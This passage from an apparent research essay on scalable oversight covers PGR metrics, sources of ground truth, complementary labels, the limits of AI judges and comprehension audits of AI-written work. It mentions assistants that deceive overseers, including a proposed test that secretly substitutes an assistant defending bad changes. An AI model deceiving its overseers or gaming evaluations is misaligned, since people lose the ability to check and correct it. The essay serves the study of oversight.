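- *Assisted accuracy* is how often they are right with the assistant.
- *Assistant-alone accuracy* is how often the assistant is right when it gives the verdict itself.

They also need the strong ceiling, which is the underlying model's best accuracy. They plot all of these against the capability gap, measured here as the share of tasks the policy completes correctly minus the share the engineers complete correctly.

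Each batch should contain the same proportion of flawed changes, so that accuracy doesn't rise merely because the policy makes fewer mistakes. Each engineer should also see only one policy's work, because engineers get better at judging with practice.

A flat curve for assisted accuracy might look like success, since the policy has improved and the engineers are still right just as often. But suppose they score 60% alone and 81% with the assistant, and the ceiling is 90%. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

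$$\frac{81-60}{90-60}=0.70.$$

If a stronger policy raises the ceiling to 98% and the other two scores stay the same, it becomes

$$\frac{81-60}{98-60}\approx 0.55.$$

Assisted accuracy would have to reach 86.6% to keep PGR at 0.70. Instead, the gap between the engineers' assisted accuracy and the accuracy the model's own ability would allow has grown from 9 to 17 percentage points.

PGR can also rise when nothing has improved. If the flaws get harder and unaided accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, while the assisted score stays at 81% and the ceiling at 90%, PGR rises to 0.78. So researchers should publish the curves as well as the ratio.

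Results on one task won't show whether assisted evaluation is scaling or stalling. When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of the strong model on language tasks and was often above 0.5 for the largest. On chess puzzles it fell as the strong model grew. It was only about 0.1 for predicting which chat replies people prefer, the closest of the three tasks to evaluation. A single high score doesn't show that a method scales either. Anthropic's automated researchers reached a PGR of 0.97, but with a strong model of 4 billion parameters and a weak one of 0.5 billion, both tiny by 2026 standards.

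### What each position predicts

The three positions predict different results on four measurements:

| Measurement | Evaluation keeps pace | Evaluation stops at checkable flaws | Evaluation need only catch severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling valid critiques from invalid ones as flaws get harder | Stays steady, because better assistants explain better | Falls towards guessing, even with better assistants | May fall for ordinary flaws but not for severe ones |
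| Engineers with the assistant, compared with the assistant alone | Do at least as well | Fall further behind, or copy its verdicts | Still stop severe failures that the assistant would approve |
| Training on assisted verdicts | True quality rises along with the engineers' scores | Scores keep rising after true quality levels off | Quality may level off, but severe failures stay rare |
| Share of severe failures missed | Stays flat or falls | Rises once people can't confirm some of them | Stays below a limit set in advance |

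For the first measurement, researchers would give the engineers a mixture of valid and invalid critiques, and rate each flaw's difficulty by how long the storage engine's designers took to find it. Suppose the engineers accept 90% of valid critiques and 10% of invalid ones when the flaws are easy, but 60% and 50% when they are hard. The gap has shrunk from 80 points to 10, so the engineers can barely tell valid critiques from invalid ones when the flaws are hard. If an assistant trained to explain itself better restores most of that gap, the optimists are right about these flaws.

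It would also help to record why each flaw got through. A better assistant might catch a flaw that this one never noticed. But if the assistant described the flaw accurately and the engineer dismissed the critique, that is evidence for the checkable-flaw ceiling.

Comparing the average accuracy of engineers who use the assistant with that of the assistant alone doesn't show whether the engineers catch its mistakes. Suppose the engineers and the assistant are each right on 90% of changes. The engineers may be copying the assistant's verdicts and catching none of its mistakes, or they may be correcting 40% of its mistakes and wrongly overruling about 4% of its correct verdicts. Either would give an average of about 90%, but only engineers who correct mistakes offer some protection against an assistant that fails or deceives them. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by looking only at the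 changes the assistant gets wrong, and by secretly substituting an assistant that defends bad changes.

To test the effect on training, researchers would train three identical copies of a policy, one on unaided verdicts, one on assisted verdicts and one on the ground truth. They would then score all three against held-out ground truth and repeat the confirmation test on each trained policy's work, which may contain fewer flaws that the engineers can confirm.

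Measuring how often evaluation misses severe failures requires a large sample. A study needs about 430 severe failures for each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 10% miss rate at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers also have to define "severe" beforehand, or they may be tempted to reclassify the failures that were missed.

If the engineers could no longer confirm subtle design flaws but still caught every change that destroys data, that would suggest both that the checkable-flaw ceiling is real and that the smaller goal is still achievable. But if they missed more severe failures as the capability gap grew, the smaller goal would also be in doubt.

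### Where the right answers could come from

All of these measurements depend on knowing the right answer when the judges don't. Anthropic concluded from its work with automated researchers that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that these researchers can improve their scores on without overfitting.

The most direct evidence comes from sandwiching experiments, in which experts who know more than the judges supply the reference answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using fuzzy tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for anyone else, and measuring how much different kinds of help improve the non-experts' judgement. But on fuzzy tasks the experts may share a mistake, and non-experts who avoid it would then be marked wrong.

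Testing evaluators with planted flaws doesn't require better experts. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to catch them with AI help. The contest would produce a list of the errors that escape and how serious they are. However, real flaws may look different from planted ones, and the unaltered papers cause another problem. If a reviewer objects to an unaltered paper, somebody has to work out whether she raised a false alarm or found a real error that the authors missed.

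Researchers can also test a model on problems that people solved after its training data ends, so it can't have memorised the answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project and comparing how well agents and people carry on from there. More finished projects are available for testing older models, because their training data ends earlier, but those models are also weaker. An agent with web access may find the published answer. An agent may also reach a different conclusion from the published one and be right. And since people have solved all of these problems, the test doesn't cover problems that are beyond people altogether.

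Some answers become known only later, such as whether a database loses payments over the next year. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast groups of related events, which would test whether they can combine evidence that depends on other evidence. Outcomes are usually visible only for work that people accepted. If the engineer rejects a change, nobody learns whether it would have been safe, so her false alarms aren't counted. A company could run a random sample of the rejected changes on a test system, but it couldn't do the same with an AI system it thought was dangerous. Outcomes also depend on luck, since a reckless change may cause no losses in a year without a power cut.

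### Specialists who can each rule something out

Sometimes no single person knows the right answer, but several people each know part of it. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

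Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" gives a *complementary label*, which rules out one option. Let $q$ be the share of questions with a complementary label on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. A system that is right always avoids it. One that is wrong lands on it with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. The system's accuracy is therefore

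$$A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an accuracy of $3\times0.9-2$, or 70%. The same calculation would work for answers from a person using an assistant.

Ruling out one option tells researchers less than knowing the right answer, so they need more labels. To match the precision of $n$ right answers, they need

$$n\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

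complementary labels. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 386 labels in place of 100. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 7,100.

The estimates were close on some standard tests. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, complementary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 90.6% for a small OpenAI model, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. The labels were much less useful for sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, where the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points with 496 reports and about 6 points with 3,269. Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways to combine AI models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

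Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these experiments from answer keys, without specialists, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. With 16 options, an error of one point in $q$ shifts the estimated accuracy by 15 points. Specialists' fields can also overlap, and the method needs a list of possible answers. For open-ended work, Yin and colleagues suggest asking the engineers responsible for different parts of a product to confirm that a bug isn't in their part. That could fail with the database change if the storage code and the network code are each correct but lose payments when they run together, because both engineers would truthfully rule out their own part.

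### Why an AI judge can't supply most of the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers might prefer to have an existing AI model mark most of the test. This can rank models in the wrong order when they are better than the judge. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its answers serve as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, so A matches the key on 95 questions and B, the better model, matches it on only 85. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions when every model is right on all the questions the judge gets right.

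Researchers can correct for the judge's bias with a small set of expert labels. They let the judge mark many answers, have experts mark a random few of them, and use the difference to adjust the average:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{judge's average on many answers}+\text{average of (true score}-\text{judge's score) on the few}.$$

The correction removes the bias, but it adds uncertainty because it rests on few labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

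$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. They then prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers (and at least half the time). The most the judge can do is halve the number of expert labels.

To see why, take 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and a judge that is also right 90% of the time. Each makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Even then, half the answers it rejects are right. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so with the judge's help, researchers need about 560 expert labels to get the precision that 1,000 would give without it. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, they need about 800.

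The proof covers right-or-wrong scores, unbiased estimation methods, and expert labels for a random sample of answers. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for a refined version of the correction above. In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, right-or-wrong verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. With probabilities, one judge also saved slightly more than half when it judged a model about five points less accurate than itself. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot replies, the saving was always below half.

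The limit of 2 depends mainly on the assumption that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each expert label worth up to 20. A higher limit therefore depends on the same claim as the optimistic position, that evaluation is easier than generation. But researchers need ground truth for a new kind of task to find out whether a judge makes so few mistakes on it.

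The result applies to the number of expert verdicts needed to measure a model's average performance, not to how well an assistant can point out a flaw in one database change. In a study of the three curves, a test that needs 2,000 expert verdicts would still need at least 1,000 with the help of an AI judge no better than the model being tested. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limit applies to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model.

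### Auditing what people understand

Even when no right answer is available, a developer can test whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes doing this with something like a thesis defence.

Independent auditors working inside the company choose a piece of research or code and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people then attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice to cram. They may use AI tools to find their way around the work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. They need a thorough grasp of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as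 it does, since nobody in the field could. If the team fails, the company can't release any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, but no individual is penalized.

Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a failing result, which they drafted with an AI model. A team runs a program that tries many ways of training a model and automatically sends the best-scoring version to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails the audit because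 it fails on implementation, even though it passes on design.

In a second example, an engineer can't explain an odd result and makes a poor case for ignoring it, but he passes the audit because he knows what was done and what remains unresolved. The audit tests only whether people understand the work, so they can pass even when the work is wrong.

A failed audit wouldn't by itself show that the team had reached the checkable-flaw ceiling. The team lead could have found the median rule in minutes if he had looked. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They found that by June 2026, reviewers of AI-assisted changes in open-source AI projects were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as reviewers had in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, and fewer comments don't prove less understanding. Giving the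 team a month to study the work after a failed audit would be more informative. If the team can then explain the work, the problem was time or attention. If capable people still can't explain it with the best available assistant, the work is probably beyond their ability to understand.

The number of random audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

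Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take two auditors about three months. They want separate auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. They acknowledge that a pilot with hardly any failures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the questions are too easy. Auditors could check the questions by asking them of a few engineers who had never read the code.
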